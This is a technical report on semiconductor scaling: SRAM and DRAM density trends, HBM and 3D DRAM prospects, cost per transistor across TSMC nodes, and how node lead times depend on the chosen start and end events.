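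Most of it came from longer bitlines. Every cell on a bitline leaks a little current even when switched off. The current from the cell being read has to stand out against the combined leakage of the others, which limits how many cells can share the wire. LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, reports that TSMC could attach at most 256 cells to a bitline with FinFETs. Nanosheets have a higher ratio of on-current to off-current and allow 512, so twice as many cells share each set of amplifiers and drivers. TSMC also linked two banks of 512 rows to behave almost like one of 1,024. The longer wires have more resistance and capacitance, so TSMC added circuits at the far end to compensate.

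The surrounding circuits are logic, so they shrink when logic does. Rahul Thukral of the design-software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that much of the gain on the first 2 nm processes came from shrinking these circuits.

Block density can therefore rise without the cell shrinking. Synopsys matched the density of TSMC's and Intel's blocks using the previous generation of transistors, though its block ran more slowly, according to IEEE Spectrum (2025). These gains are also limited. Cells already fill 84% of the block, so removing all the surrounding circuits would raise density by only 19%.

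### A14's smaller cell

TSMC is due to present A14 at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM) on 12 December 2026. According to IT之家, its paper gives a cell area below 0.017 µm² and describes the cell as the smallest in the world. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* calculates that this is at least 19% smaller than N2's cell, "if achieved". About 24% more cells would fit in each square millimetre. If the cells fill the same 84% of a block, block density would reach about 47 megabits per mm².

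Figures reported before a conference can be wrong. Before TSMC presented N2 at the same meeting two years earlier, Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gave the area of N2's SRAM cell as about 0.0175 µm², small enough to have ended the stall then. TSMC's summary of its later N2 memory paper gives 0.021 µm².

TSMC's other claims for A14 make a real shrink more likely this time. A 100 mm² chip with TSMC's usual mixture has 50 mm² of logic, 30 mm² of SRAM and 20 mm² of analog circuits. With the gains in logic and chip density listed in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*, the logic would shrink to 40.7 mm² and the whole chip to 83.3 mm². If the SRAM stayed the same size, the analog circuits would have to shrink by 37%, which is implausible because they usually shrink much less than logic. With the smaller SRAM cell, they would have to shrink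 by only 8%. The same calculation for N2, using its 10% gain in block density, requires the analog circuits to shrink by 10%. All these numbers come from TSMC, but they are consistent with each other.

Nanosheets could also help the cell shrink now. Their width is adjustable, so Intel's engineers, whom LaPedus quotes, can give the access and pull-down transistors different widths to balance reading and writing more precisely. Thukral expected more flexible widths and lower leakage to shrink the cell on nodes after the first 2 nm processes, and A14 uses TSMC's second generation of nanosheets.

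快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, dates the SRAM stall from N5 in 2020 and says A14 could end it after about eight years. A 24% gain in density would technically end the stall, but over eight years it averages only 2.7% a year, a rate at which density would take 26 years to double. Measured from N7 in 2018, the rate is 4.7% a year, still less than half the rate for logic over the same decade.

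A14 looks more like one late step than a return to regular shrinking. Its successor in 2029, A13, is an optical shrink, meaning TSMC prints nearly the same design slightly smaller. SemiWiki, an industry website, reports that this reduces chip area by 6%. If the SRAM cell shrinks in proportion, it will measure about 0.016 µm². Moving the power wires to the back of the chip is unlikely to help, since Intel found that putting the power connections inside the cell made the cell significantly larger. A bigger reduction may require designs that stack one type of transistor on top of the other. A second cut of 15% or more within about three years of A14 would be good evidence that SRAM scaling had resumed.

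### DRAM cells and their node names

快科技 also warns that A14's gain does not carry over to DRAM, which has a different cell and manufacturing process. To read a bit, a DRAM chip turns on the cell's transistor, which connects the cell's capacitor to a bitline. The capacitor's charge moves the bitline's voltage slightly up or down, and an amplifier detects the change. Reading empties the capacitor, so the chip has to write the bit back. The chip also refreshes every cell at regular intervals, which *Towards Memory Specialization* (Li, Abdurraman and colleagues, 2025) gives as every 32 milliseconds for DDR5 memory.

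Engineers express a DRAM cell's area as a multiple of F², where F is the half-pitch. A line and the gap beside it take up 2F, so the smallest cell at the crossing of one wordline and one bitline measures 2F × 2F, or 4F². Older DRAM cells measured 4F × 2F, or 8F², because the transistor lay flat and needed room beside the capacitor's contact. The industry later rearranged the cell to measure 3F × 2F, or 6F², and still uses that layout.

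For a half-pitch of 11.3 nm, F² is about 128 nm². An 8F² cell would cover 1,022 nm², a 6F² cell 766 nm² and a 4F² cell 511 nm². The cells of a 16-gigabit chip would take up at least 13 mm² in the 6F² layout and 9 mm² in the 4F² layout. Amplifiers, decoders and other circuits need additional area, and real cells can be somewhat larger than the formula predicts because not every line runs at the tightest pitch.

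DRAM makers stopped publishing exact half-pitches when these fell below 20 nm. They named the generations 1x, 1y and 1z, then 1a, 1b, 1c and 1d, though Micron uses Greek letters for the later ones. The table gives approximate industry figures, except for the half-pitch of 1c, which comes from Jung, Min and Kim (2026), in *NOVA*. Each date is when the first maker reached production.

| Label | First production | Half-pitch | 6F² |
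|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 2016 | about 18 nm | 1,940 nm² |
| 1y | 2017 | about 17 nm | 1,730 nm² |
| 1z | 2019 | about 16 nm | 1,540 nm² |
| 1a | 2021 | about 14 nm | 1,180 nm² |
| 1b | 2022 | 12 to 13 nm | 940 nm² |
| 1c | 2025 | 11.3 nm | 770 nm² |
| 1d | planned | 10 to 11 nm | 660 nm² |

DRAM labels are closer to real lengths than logic names are, but they still don't show how large each step is. The density implied by the formula rose about 12% from 1x to 1y and about 31% from 1z to 1a.

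### How fast DRAM density is growing

At the classical pace of 26% to 41% a year, DRAM density would grow 10- to 32-fold in a decade, before counting any gain from a better cell layout. A common estimate for recent years is about a doubling per decade, or 7% a year. The half-pitches in the table suggest somewhat faster growth for the cells alone. From 1x in 2016 to 1c in 2025, the area given by the formula fell by a factor of 2.5, which corresponds to density growth of 11% a year, or a doubling in just under seven years. Chip density can grow more slowly than cell density because the circuits around the cells do not shrink as quickly. A rounding error of 1 nm in the half-pitch of 1x would also change the total gain by more than 10%.

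Both rates are far below the old one, but above zero. Li and colleagues write that DRAM has "stopped scaling", but their argument is mainly about cost, and they say that smaller cells remain technically feasible. DRAM's density growth has slowed about as much as logic's, and since 2020 DRAM has shrunk more than SRAM.

### Capacitors, leakage and weak signals

The capacitor is the main obstacle to shrinking DRAM. Its capacitance depends on the area of its electrodes and the thickness and material of the insulator between them. DRAM makers build it as a tall, narrow column to fit a large surface on a small base. The side of a column has an area of π × diameter × height. If the half-pitch shrinks from 18 to 11.3 nm and the diameter shrinks in proportion, the column has to be 1.6 times as tall to keep the same area, and its ratio of height to width rises 2.5-fold.

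Factories have to etch such columns straight and evenly across billions of cells, and Dayo and colleagues say the cost of this etching is a primary limit on DRAM. A thinner insulator would increase capacitance without a taller column, but it would leak more charge. A better insulating material avoids that trade-off only if it can coat the inside of a very deep hole evenly.

A smaller capacitor gives a weaker signal. DRAM usually charges the bitline to half the supply voltage V before a read. If the cell has capacitance C and the bitline has capacitance B, the voltage changes by:

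ΔV = (V ÷ 2) × C ÷ (C + B)

Suppose the supply is 1.1 V, the cell's capacitance is 10 femtofarads and the bitline's is 30. The signal is then 0.55 V × 10 ÷ 40, or about 138 mV. If the cell's capacitance falls to 7 femtofarads and nothing else changes, the signal drops to 104 mV. The signal must exceed the mismatch between the amplifier's transistors.

Leakage reduces the signal further between refreshes. A transistor with a short channel does not turn off completely, so DRAM transistors have complicated shapes that lengthen the path under the gate. Repeatedly switching one row on and off can also drain charge from its neighbours, an effect called rowhammer. Refreshing more often replaces the lost charge but uses energy and keeps the memory busy. Jung and colleagues add that a cell's resistance rises as it shrinks. They project that below 10 nm, the capacitance of 6F² cells will fall short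 of what DRAM needs.

### Smaller cells and cheaper bits

More expensive wafers can cancel the savings from smaller cells. Dayo and colleagues say this has already happened in DRAM, and that the cost per byte "has been flat for over a decade". Li and colleagues describe stagnation over the past 15 years. The two papers share several authors, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Price data support a weaker version of the claim. TrendForce's contract prices for standard PC memory chips work out at roughly $2.50 per gigabyte at the low point of 2016, more than $8 at the peak in 2018 and $1.30 at the low point of 2023. With swings this large, the apparent trend depends on which years are compared. Comparing the two low points removes much of the cycle and shows that prices fell by about half in seven years, or 9% a year.

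The makers were selling at a loss in 2023, however, so their costs had fallen by less than prices. If prices had fallen by the 29% a year that the ITRS roadmap considered necessary, they would have dropped by 91% between 2016 and 2023. Calling prices "flat" is too strong, but they have fallen much more slowly than they used to. They have also fallen more slowly than cell density has grown, which suggests that more expensive processing has absorbed part of the gain from each shrink.

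### The memory shortage of 2026

Demand from AI data centres made memory scarce and expensive in 2026. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026.

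High prices alone do not show that DRAM has reached a scaling limit. The supply of bits is the number of wafers multiplied by the number of working bits per wafer. Scaling affects only the number of working bits per wafer, which was still rising during the shortage as makers brought 1c into mass production. Prices also rose steeply in the 2017–2018 shortage, then fell below their earlier level without any new kind of cell.

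The product mix also affects supply. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM beside an AI processor, needs more silicon per bit than ordinary memory. Micron has said that HBM3E needs about three times as much as DDR5. At that ratio, if makers moved 20% of their wafers from DDR5 to HBM, they would produce about 13% fewer bits in total, even though the cells had not changed.

Slow scaling makes a shortage harder to end. When a factory converts a production line from 1b to 1c, the same wafers hold about 22% more cells, whereas a classical node would have doubled the number. More of the increase in supply now has to come from new factories, which take years to build. To separate the effects of slow scaling from those of a shortage, a forecaster can look at bits per wafer on successive nodes and at whether prices fall back once the new factories open.

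### Upright transistors and 3D DRAM

The nearest alternative to a smaller half-pitch is the 4F² cell. Its transistor stands upright beneath the capacitor, so the channel takes up no extra width. At the same half-pitch, 4F² cells are 1.5 times as dense as 6F² cells. A maker could instead use the 4F² design to print larger features at the same density. A 4F² cell with a half-pitch of 13.8 nm covers the same area as a 6F² cell at 11.3 nm, so wires about as far apart as those of 1a would give the cell density of 1c.

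Makers can also build the amplifiers and other peripheral circuits on a separate wafer and bond it to the one with the cells. Jung and colleagues estimate that combining this with the 4F² cell would double density. Bonding does not necessarily lower the cost per bit, since the factory has to process two wafers for each finished one.

Jung and colleagues regard 4F² as the main candidate for the nodes below 10 nm, which the industry calls 0a, 0b and 0c. The five steps from 1x to 1c took about nine years. If 1d and 0a follow at the same average pace, 0a would reach production in about 2028 or 2029. That estimate may be optimistic for a node that introduces a new transistor.

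Monolithic 3D DRAM would go further by building many layers of cells on one wafer. Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, is already built this way. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes a flash chip from SK hynix with 321 layers and 21 gigabits per mm². But a flash cell, unlike a conventional DRAM cell, has no separate capacitor. In most 3D DRAM designs the capacitor lies on its side, so each cell takes up much more of the wafer, and the chip needs many layers just to match the density of existing DRAM.

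According to Jung and colleagues, 3D DRAM needs at least 30 layers to match the density of 6F² cells on the 1b node. The most advanced prototypes from DRAM makers have five. If density grows in proportion to the number of layers, a five-layer chip would have about a sixth of the density of 1b, and matching 1c would take about 37 layers. Dayo and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what 3D DRAM will cost.

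Memory makers are still working on 3D DRAM. Samsung presented "Vertically Stacked DRAM Technology for Scaling Evolution" at the 2026 VLSI Symposium (*2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions*). SK hynix's November 2025 roadmap places 3D DRAM between 2029 and 2031. Going from five layers to more than 30 in that time would be a large step, so volume production is more plausible near the end of that range.

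### Stacking finished chips in HBM

HBM increases capacity by thinning finished ordinary DRAM chips, stacking them and connecting them with vertical wires, rather than by making layers of cells on one wafer. The first generation had four chips in a stack, according to Li and colleagues, and HBM3E and HBM4 have up to 16. This gives up to four times the capacity in the same area of the package without shrinking the cells.

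Stacking chips in HBM does not reduce the silicon needed for each bit. A stack of 16 chips still uses 16 chips' worth of wafer, and the vertical wires take up space on each chip. A stacking fault can also ruin working chips. HBM can therefore replace shrinking where the constraint is space beside the processor, but not where it is the cost or supply of bits.

Stacking also has a limit. Li and colleagues read the HBM roadmap as showing no further gain beyond 20 chips, because of the complexity and cost of packaging. Going from 16 chips to 20 would add 25% to capacity per stack, and further increases would again depend on denser chips. Jung and colleagues report that capacity per stack stayed the same from HBM3E to HBM4, even though the DRAM node advanced from 1a to 1c. Part of the reason is probably that HBM4 has twice as many data connections, which take up area.

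SK hynix's roadmap lists 16-chip HBM4 and its successor, HBM4E, for 2026 to 2028, and HBM5 for 2029 to 2031, the same period as the company's 3D DRAM. So until then, much of the growth in memory capacity beside AI processors will have to come from stacking finished chips.

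## Checking whether a smaller transistor is still a cheaper one

TSMC's logic density is still growing by 6% to 8% a year, but this makes transistors cheaper only if wafer prices rise more slowly than density. For decades, wafer prices did rise more slowly. According to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, cost per transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year during the classical period.

The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) records a 2001 talk by Robert Doering of Texas Instruments. Doering thought it "entirely likely" that manufacturing costs would stop progress before engineers ran out of ways to make transistors smaller.

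### The formula and a worked case

Cost per working transistor = P ÷ (A × D × Y)

P is the price of a finished wafer, A its usable area, D the number of transistors per square millimetre and Y the yield, meaning the share of chips that work.

A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 70,700 mm², but rectangular chips cannot fill a circle. About 63 chips the size of Nvidia's H100 fit on a wafer, covering 73% of it. Each H100 has 80 billion transistors. If the wafer costs $16,000, a rumoured price for N5, and 60% of the chips work, a billion working transistors cost about $5.30.

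When the same kind of chip moves to a new node, the usable wafer area hardly changes, so the ratio of new to old cost per transistor is the wafer price ratio divided by the density and yield ratios. TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) gives a price of $25,000 to $27,000 for a 3 nm wafer. At the midpoint of that range, a $30,000 N2 wafer costs 1.15 times as much as an N3 wafer. TSMC claims that N2 has 1.15 times the chip density of N3, so at equal yield the cost per transistor stays the same.

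Small changes in the inputs alter that answer. In the same month, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) mentioned a price of about $20,000 for 3 nm wafers. The table shows how using this price, or changing other inputs, would affect the answer.

| Assumption | Price ratio | Density ratio | Yield ratio | Cost per transistor, N2 compared with N3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
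| Base case | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.00 | no change |
| N3 wafers cost $20,000 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.00 | +30% |
| The chip is all logic | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.00 | −4% |
| 70% of N2 chips work, and 80% of N3 chips | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.875 | +15% |
| TSMC raises N3 prices by 15% and leaves N2 alone | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 | −13% |

Yield matters most for large chips. If defects land at random, the share of chips without one is e^(−area × defects per unit area). Suppose N3 has 0.10 defects per square centimetre and N2, being newer, has 0.15. For a chip that measures 100 mm² on N3, yield falls from 90% to 88%, which raises the cost per transistor by about 3%. For an 800 mm² chip, yield falls from 45% to 35%, which raises it by 28%. Makers of large processors recover part of this loss by switching off faulty cores and selling the rest of the chip.

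A16, TSMC's node with backside power, looks worse. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* reports a rumoured price of $45,000 per wafer for nodes beyond N2 and infers that it refers to A16. A16 is 7% to 10% denser than N2P, so if N2P wafers also cost $30,000, each A16 transistor would cost 36% to 40% more than an N2P one.

### Published estimates since 28 nm

TSMC began mass production at 28 nm around 2012, and some analysts think transistors have not become cheaper since. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip-stacking company MonolithIC 3D, made this argument in 2014. Milind Shah of Google reached the same conclusion in a course at the IEDM conference in 2023. Or-Bach quotes Shah's finding that cost scaling "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Shah's data showed a small increase in the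 cost per transistor. Or-Bach has a commercial interest in the claim, since stacking chips is an alternative to shrinking them, but Google buys chips and has no such product to sell.

Intel disagreed at the time. Or-Bach (2015), in *Intel -- The Litmus Test*, describes an Intel chart in which the cost per transistor fell steadily and then faster at 14 and 10 nm, though 10 nm was not yet in production. The consulting firm International Business Strategies (IBS) took a position in between. In 2012 it had projected that logic gates would become more expensive at 20 and 16/14 nm, but Handel Jones (2015), in *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs*, expected costs to improve at 10 nm.

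*Defying Moore*, in *Communications of the ACM*, says that cost gains beyond 12/10 nm are less than 18% per node, but its table only partly supports this. The cost per transistor falls by 38% from 12 to 7 nm, then by 16% to 5 nm and 4% to 3 nm. Even if 10 nm counts as a step between 12 and 7 nm, those two steps average 21%. The table draws on a 2017 scaling study and a 2019 news article, both of which predate volume production of N5. Its figures are also hard to reconcile with each other, because multiplying the wafer price by the transistor area for 3 nm gives 0.37 of the 12 nm cost, but the table lists 0.50.

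A separate model from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, fits the 18% figure better. CSET estimated what a foundry would charge for a large chip on each node. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* lists the prices as $331 at 16/12 nm, $274 at 10 nm, $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. The price falls by 17% and then 15%, but rises by 2% at 5 nm.

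CSET's result for 5 nm depends on an optimistic density. Its wafer and chip prices imply 1.78 times as many working chips per wafer as at 7 nm, close to TSMC's claim of 1.8 times the logic density. With the measured density increase of 1.52 times, the cost per transistor would have risen by 20%. But CSET's 5 nm wafer price is probably too high, as the chip cost modeller Scotten Jones argued at the time. At the rumoured TSMC wafer prices of $10,000 for 7 nm and $16,000 for 5 nm, the same measured density gives a rise of only 5%.

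For the next step, from N5 to N3E, Patel and Ahmad estimated that wafers cost 35% more. Transistors are then about 13% cheaper in a design that gets the full 56% gain in logic density. A typical chip, with SRAM and analog circuits, gets about 30% more density, so its transistors cost 4% more. The most pessimistic recent estimate, from Bajarin's *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026), is that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 on N5 and $11 on A16. Bajarin is more confident that the cost rises than of the exact figures, and gives a range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens.

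| Estimate | Nodes | What it measures | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, in Or-Bach | 28 nm onwards | cost of 100 million gates | flat or slightly up |
| Intel, in Or-Bach | up to 10 nm | Intel's own cost, partly projected | steady fall |
| *Defying Moore* | 12, 7, 5 and 3 nm | based on wafer prices, partly projected | −38%, −16%, −4% |
| CSET | 16/12, 10, 7 and 5 nm | modelled selling price | −17%, −15%, +2% |
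| Patel and Ahmad | N5 to N3E | estimated wafer price | −13% to +4% |
| Bajarin | N5 to A16 | modelled cost for a large AI chip | about +100% |

The estimates differ mainly for the years between 28 and 7 nm, when Google's data show no drop in cost per transistor and the others mostly show one. After 7 nm, none of them shows a drop close to the earlier rate of about 30% per node.

### Selling price and manufacturing cost

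A buyer cares about the selling price of a wafer, but only the manufacturing cost shows whether the technology itself has become more expensive. TSMC does not comment on its prices, so even the "list prices" in news reports are rumours. Prices also vary by customer, and Apple, for example, probably pays less than others.

Cost models differ in what they leave out. *Economics in the 3D Era* (Jones, 2020) assumes a newly built factory for every node and excludes yield losses and design costs. This makes nodes comparable at the same age, but it understates the cost of a new node whose yields are still low.

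A node's age matters because TSMC writes off its equipment over five years, after which the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half, according to *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020). Foundries keep much of this saving, so they earn higher margins on old nodes than on new ones. TSMC expected N2 to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. If buyers pay the same per transistor on N2 and N3, as in the base case above, and TSMC earns a lower margin on N2, then N2's transistors currently cost more to make.

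Market power can push prices up even when costs stay the same. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, rose from 54.1% in the second quarter of 2023 (TSMC, 2023) to 67.7% three years later (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). If costs per wafer had not changed, that increase would correspond to 42% higher prices. The true effect is smaller, because TSMC's factories were less busy in 2023 and idle equipment raises the cost of each wafer.

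TSMC had about 73% of the world's foundry revenue in early 2026 and Samsung about 7%, according to *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* (董). The same article reports price increases of up to 15% on some N3 wafers in 2026, and of up to 10% on 28 nm and other old nodes whose prices had not changed for three years. Physical limits cannot explain the increase on 28 nm, a process more than ten years old. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) describes plans to raise prices on advanced nodes by another 5% to 10% in 2027, with a further 10% to 15% for customers who want extra capacity.

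If these increases raise the price of N3 but not N2, N2 will appear to have restored the old fall in cost per transistor, as in the last row of the first table. Comparing launch prices avoids this error, but it doesn't remove the effect of rising margins.

### Why wafers cost more to make

Newer processes need more steps and more expensive machines. N5 exposes up to 14 layers with EUV. The first version of N3 used about 25, and TSMC cut this to 19 in N3E, partly by replacing double exposures with single ones. Backside power adds more steps, including bonding each processed wafer to a blank one before thinning the processed wafer.

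Factories have become more expensive as a result. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at N2 and A16. Morphy's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* cites an IBS estimate of $28 billion for a 2 nm factory of that size, $8 billion more than for a 3 nm one. Chipmakers can also reuse less of their old equipment. Bajarin puts reuse at 60% to 70% in the last major transition and says it is now falling sharply.

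These figures give a rough capital cost per wafer. About 80% of a new factory's cost is equipment, according to Patel and Ahmad. If TSMC writes this off over five years and the buildings over ten, and the factory runs at full capacity, each wafer carries about $4,800 of capital cost at N5, $6,000 at N3 and $8,400 at N2. Capital cost per wafer therefore rises by $3,600 from N5 to N2, while the rumoured launch price rises by $14,000, so more expensive factories explain only about a quarter of the price rise. The rest must come from materials, maintenance, research and higher profits.

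TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* estimates that processing a wafer in Arizona costs TSMC less than 10% more than in Taiwan.

### The cost of designing a chip

Design cost belongs outside the formula because a company pays it once per chip design, however many wafers it buys. For example, Scotten Jones puts a set of masks at $1.2 million for 28 nm and $10.5 million for 7 nm. The 7 nm set adds $105 to the cost of each wafer when spread over 100,000 wafers, but $105,000 when spread over 100.

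Estimates of the full design cost are much larger and less reliable. IBS estimates that a chip costs $222 million to design at 7 nm, $436 million at 5 nm and $650 million at 3 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond*. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports IBS's estimate of $725 million for 2 nm, including about $314 million for software. Much of that software would be needed on any node.

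IBS's estimates also vary. In 2018 it put a 5 nm design at $542 million. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* objects that if this were true, only two or three such chips would exist. Tom's Hardware suggests that the $725 million may cover a whole family of products. TSMC's customers do not seem deterred, since N2 was expected to have four times as many new designs as N5 in its second year of production.

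Even so, a company benefits from a cheaper transistor only if it sells enough chips to recover the fixed costs. Suppose a phone processor costs $40 to make on N3E, which is 13%, or about $6, less than the same design on N5. At IBS's prices the N3E design costs $214 million more, so the company would have to sell about 35 million chips to recover the difference. Most chip companies cannot sell that many, though Apple easily can.

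### Why AI companies buy new nodes anyway

Many buyers of AI chips care more about performance per watt than about the cost of a transistor, because using less power can save them more than the extra silicon costs. TSMC says A16 uses up to 20% less power than N2P at the same speed. For an AI processor the size of an H100, with 60% of chips working, raising the wafer price from $30,000 to $45,000 adds about $400 to the cost of each working chip. If the processor and its cooling draw 1.2 kW for four years and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power bill is about $3,400. Cutting that bill by 20% saves about $670.

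The same wafer price would add about $30 to a phone processor, and a phone uses only about a dollar of electricity a year. This is consistent with IT之家's report that Nvidia will be the first to use A16 and that Apple is expected to skip it.

The power saving is worth more when a data centre cannot get more electricity. If chips use 20% less power for the same work, the data centre can do 25% more work with the same supply, and the extra computing can be worth far more than the electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems doubled every year, even though performance per watt improved by 34% a year. Both better chip designs and new nodes contributed to that improvement.

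TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said that the bottleneck is "TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption" (CNAS, 2026). If so, buyers want as much computing as possible from each wafer, and A16's gains in density (7% to 10%) and speed (up to 10%) matter more than its power savings.

Better chip design can also improve efficiency without a new node. In simulations from *Defying Moore*, a specialised 12 nm chip ran AI training with about six times the power efficiency of Nvidia's 7 nm A100. Nobody has built that chip. A company that could afford the newer node as well would use it with the better design.

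So shrinking transistors has largely stopped making them cheaper, but it is still worth paying for, though it now depends on fewer customers. High-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 22%. Bajarin argues that without AI, rising costs would have slowed the leading edge much more. A sharp fall in AI spending could therefore delay later nodes even if TSMC had no technical problems making them.

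## Choosing when the lead time of a node starts and ends

A node's lead time depends on which events a forecaster chooses as its start and end, and published figures often leave out one or both. TSMC's N2 took more than eight years to reach volume production counting from the first paper on stacked nanosheets, but about seven months counting from the first customer design announced for it.

### From a first paper to a chip on sale

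A new kind of transistor usually appears first in a conference paper. Researchers build a few devices, sometimes with methods far too slow for a factory, and measure how well they switch. Later, a team connects enough of the transistors to make a working circuit. SRAM is a common choice because its many cells expose rare faults.

The foundry then gives its customers a design kit, a set of files with the layout rules and models of how the transistors behave. Foundries release these kits privately in numbered drafts, and large customers start work on early drafts, so a kit rarely has one public date.

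In the next step, called tape-out, a customer sends its finished design to the foundry for manufacture. The first chips come back some months later. If they have faults, the customer corrects the design and tapes it out again.

In risk production, the foundry makes chips from customers' designs before it has fully qualified the process. Volume production follows once the process and products have passed their tests. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, chief executive C. C. Wei said A14 should enter risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

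The finished chips still have to go into packages and then into phones or servers, so the first product can reach buyers many months after volume production starts. The node takes even longer to bring in a sizeable share of the foundry's revenue.

"Volume production" can also refer to a single factory. TSMC plans to start volume production of 3 nm chips at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027 and at another new plant in Tainan in 2028, although the node itself entered production in 2022.

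### The ramp in the 2009 roadmap

ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2009) puts most of these stages on one chart, counting months before and after the start of production. The first device papers appear up to about 12 years before production, and the first circuit papers up to about 5 years before. Between 8 and 6 years before, the roadmap's research groups hand the technology over to the groups that plan manufacturing processes. The last two years go mainly to developing the factory's machines, from early "alpha" and then "beta" versions to production tools.

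The roadmap's example is a transistor whose channel is made of a compound semiconductor, which electrons move through faster than silicon. The first papers came out in 2007, and the roadmap expected the handover in 2011 and production in 2019. But leading-edge logic still uses silicon channels. A 12-year lead time therefore describes technologies that succeed, and a forecaster who averages only those will be too optimistic about a new device, which may never reach production.

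The 2009 edition added the long research phase because the roadmap's research groups had asked for the chart to include much earlier papers. The previous version, which Allan (2002) reproduces in *The International Technology Roadmap For Semiconductors (ITRS)*, starts only 24 months before production and places the "first conference papers" within that period. The difference between the two charts therefore doesn't show that development became six times slower.

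According to the 2009 edition's glossary, research papers typically appear 24 to 36 months before the production ramp. This makes sense if it means papers about processes already close to manufacture. The time "from paper to production" can therefore mean either 2 or 12 years within the same edition.

Lead times for memory chips have a similar spread. In the glossary, a demonstration is the first working sample, and an introduction is the first small batch of samples for customers, typically fewer than 1,000 chips. A company demonstrated a one-gigabit DRAM chip in 1997. The roadmap's targets were introduction in 1999, two years after the demonstration, and production in 2005, eight years after it. Demonstration chips are often too large to sell, and some exceed the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

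### What the roadmap counts as production

ITRS's definition of production requires a qualified process and a qualified product. A product is qualified once customers have approved it for shipping, which can take one to twelve months after they receive samples. A slow customer can therefore delay the production date by most of a year, even if the factory has no problems.

In the roadmap, a factory starts about 20 wafers a month at month zero, and one designed for 20,000 wafers a month takes nine to twelve months to reach full capacity. If each wafer holds 430 chips of 140 mm² and 70% of them work, output rises over that time from about 6,000 to 6 million working chips a month. A company can truthfully announce production at 6,000 chips a month, but that is far too few to launch a phone.

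Finally, a second company has to follow the first. *Semiconductor Technology ITRS Roadmap*, an earlier account by the same Intel engineer, Allan, requires this "within three months". The 2009 glossary keeps that limit, but the main text loosens it to "typically within three months" and allows for the second company sometimes taking longer.

This rule can change the measured lead time by years. *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends* (Allan, 2010) gives two dates for high-k metal gates, which replaced the materials of the gate and its insulator to reduce leakage. The first company had them in production in 2007 and the second in 2009. The slides show the same two-year gap for the next version.

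The rule made sense for a roadmap that equipment suppliers used to see when the industry as a whole would need new machines. It works badly now that only three companies make leading-edge logic and one is often ahead of the others. Samsung announced "initial production" of a 3 nm process with nanosheets in June 2022, and Intel followed with 18A in 2025. By the roadmap's standard, nanosheets arrived in 2025, three years after Samsung's announcement.

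The production date for the 2 nm class depends on which processes count as equivalent. Samsung, Intel and TSMC all started producing nodes with that label or a similar one in 2025, so a second company followed within months. But the logic cells in TSMC's N2 are about 28% denser than those in Intel's 18A. If a rival has to match N2's density, no second company has followed yet, and N2 has no production date under the rule.

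Companies also announce production at different points in the ramp. When Samsung announced 3 nm production, the first known use of the process was in cryptocurrency mining machines, which need small, simple chips. TSMC announced volume production of its own 3 nm process six months later, but it was the first to make complex chips in large numbers, which Apple put into millions of phones the following autumn.

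### N2 from each start to each end

The table below measures N2's lead time from seven possible starting points. TSMC said only that volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2025, so the calculation uses the middle of that quarter as the end date. The risk-production date is the one TSMC had scheduled. The design kit has no row because it has no single public date.

| Start | Date | To volume production (Q4 2025) | To Apple's first N2 product on sale (September 2026) |
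|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on stacked nanosheets by IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries | June 2017 | 8.4 years | 9.3 years |
| IBM's "2 nm" nanosheet test chip | May 2021 | 4.5 years | 5.4 years |
| TSMC's announcement of N2 | June 2022 | 3.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Risk production | late 2024 | about 1 year | about 1.8 years |
| TSMC's paper on the N2 process | December 2024 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
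| TSMC's paper on N2 SRAM | February 2025 | 0.7 years | 1.6 years |
| AMD's announcement of a tape-out | April 2025 | 0.6 years | 1.4 years |

The longest lead time is about 16 times the shortest. Even the lead time in the first row could start earlier, because by about 1990 researchers had described transistors whose gate surrounds the channel. Starting there would give N2 a lead time of about 35 years.

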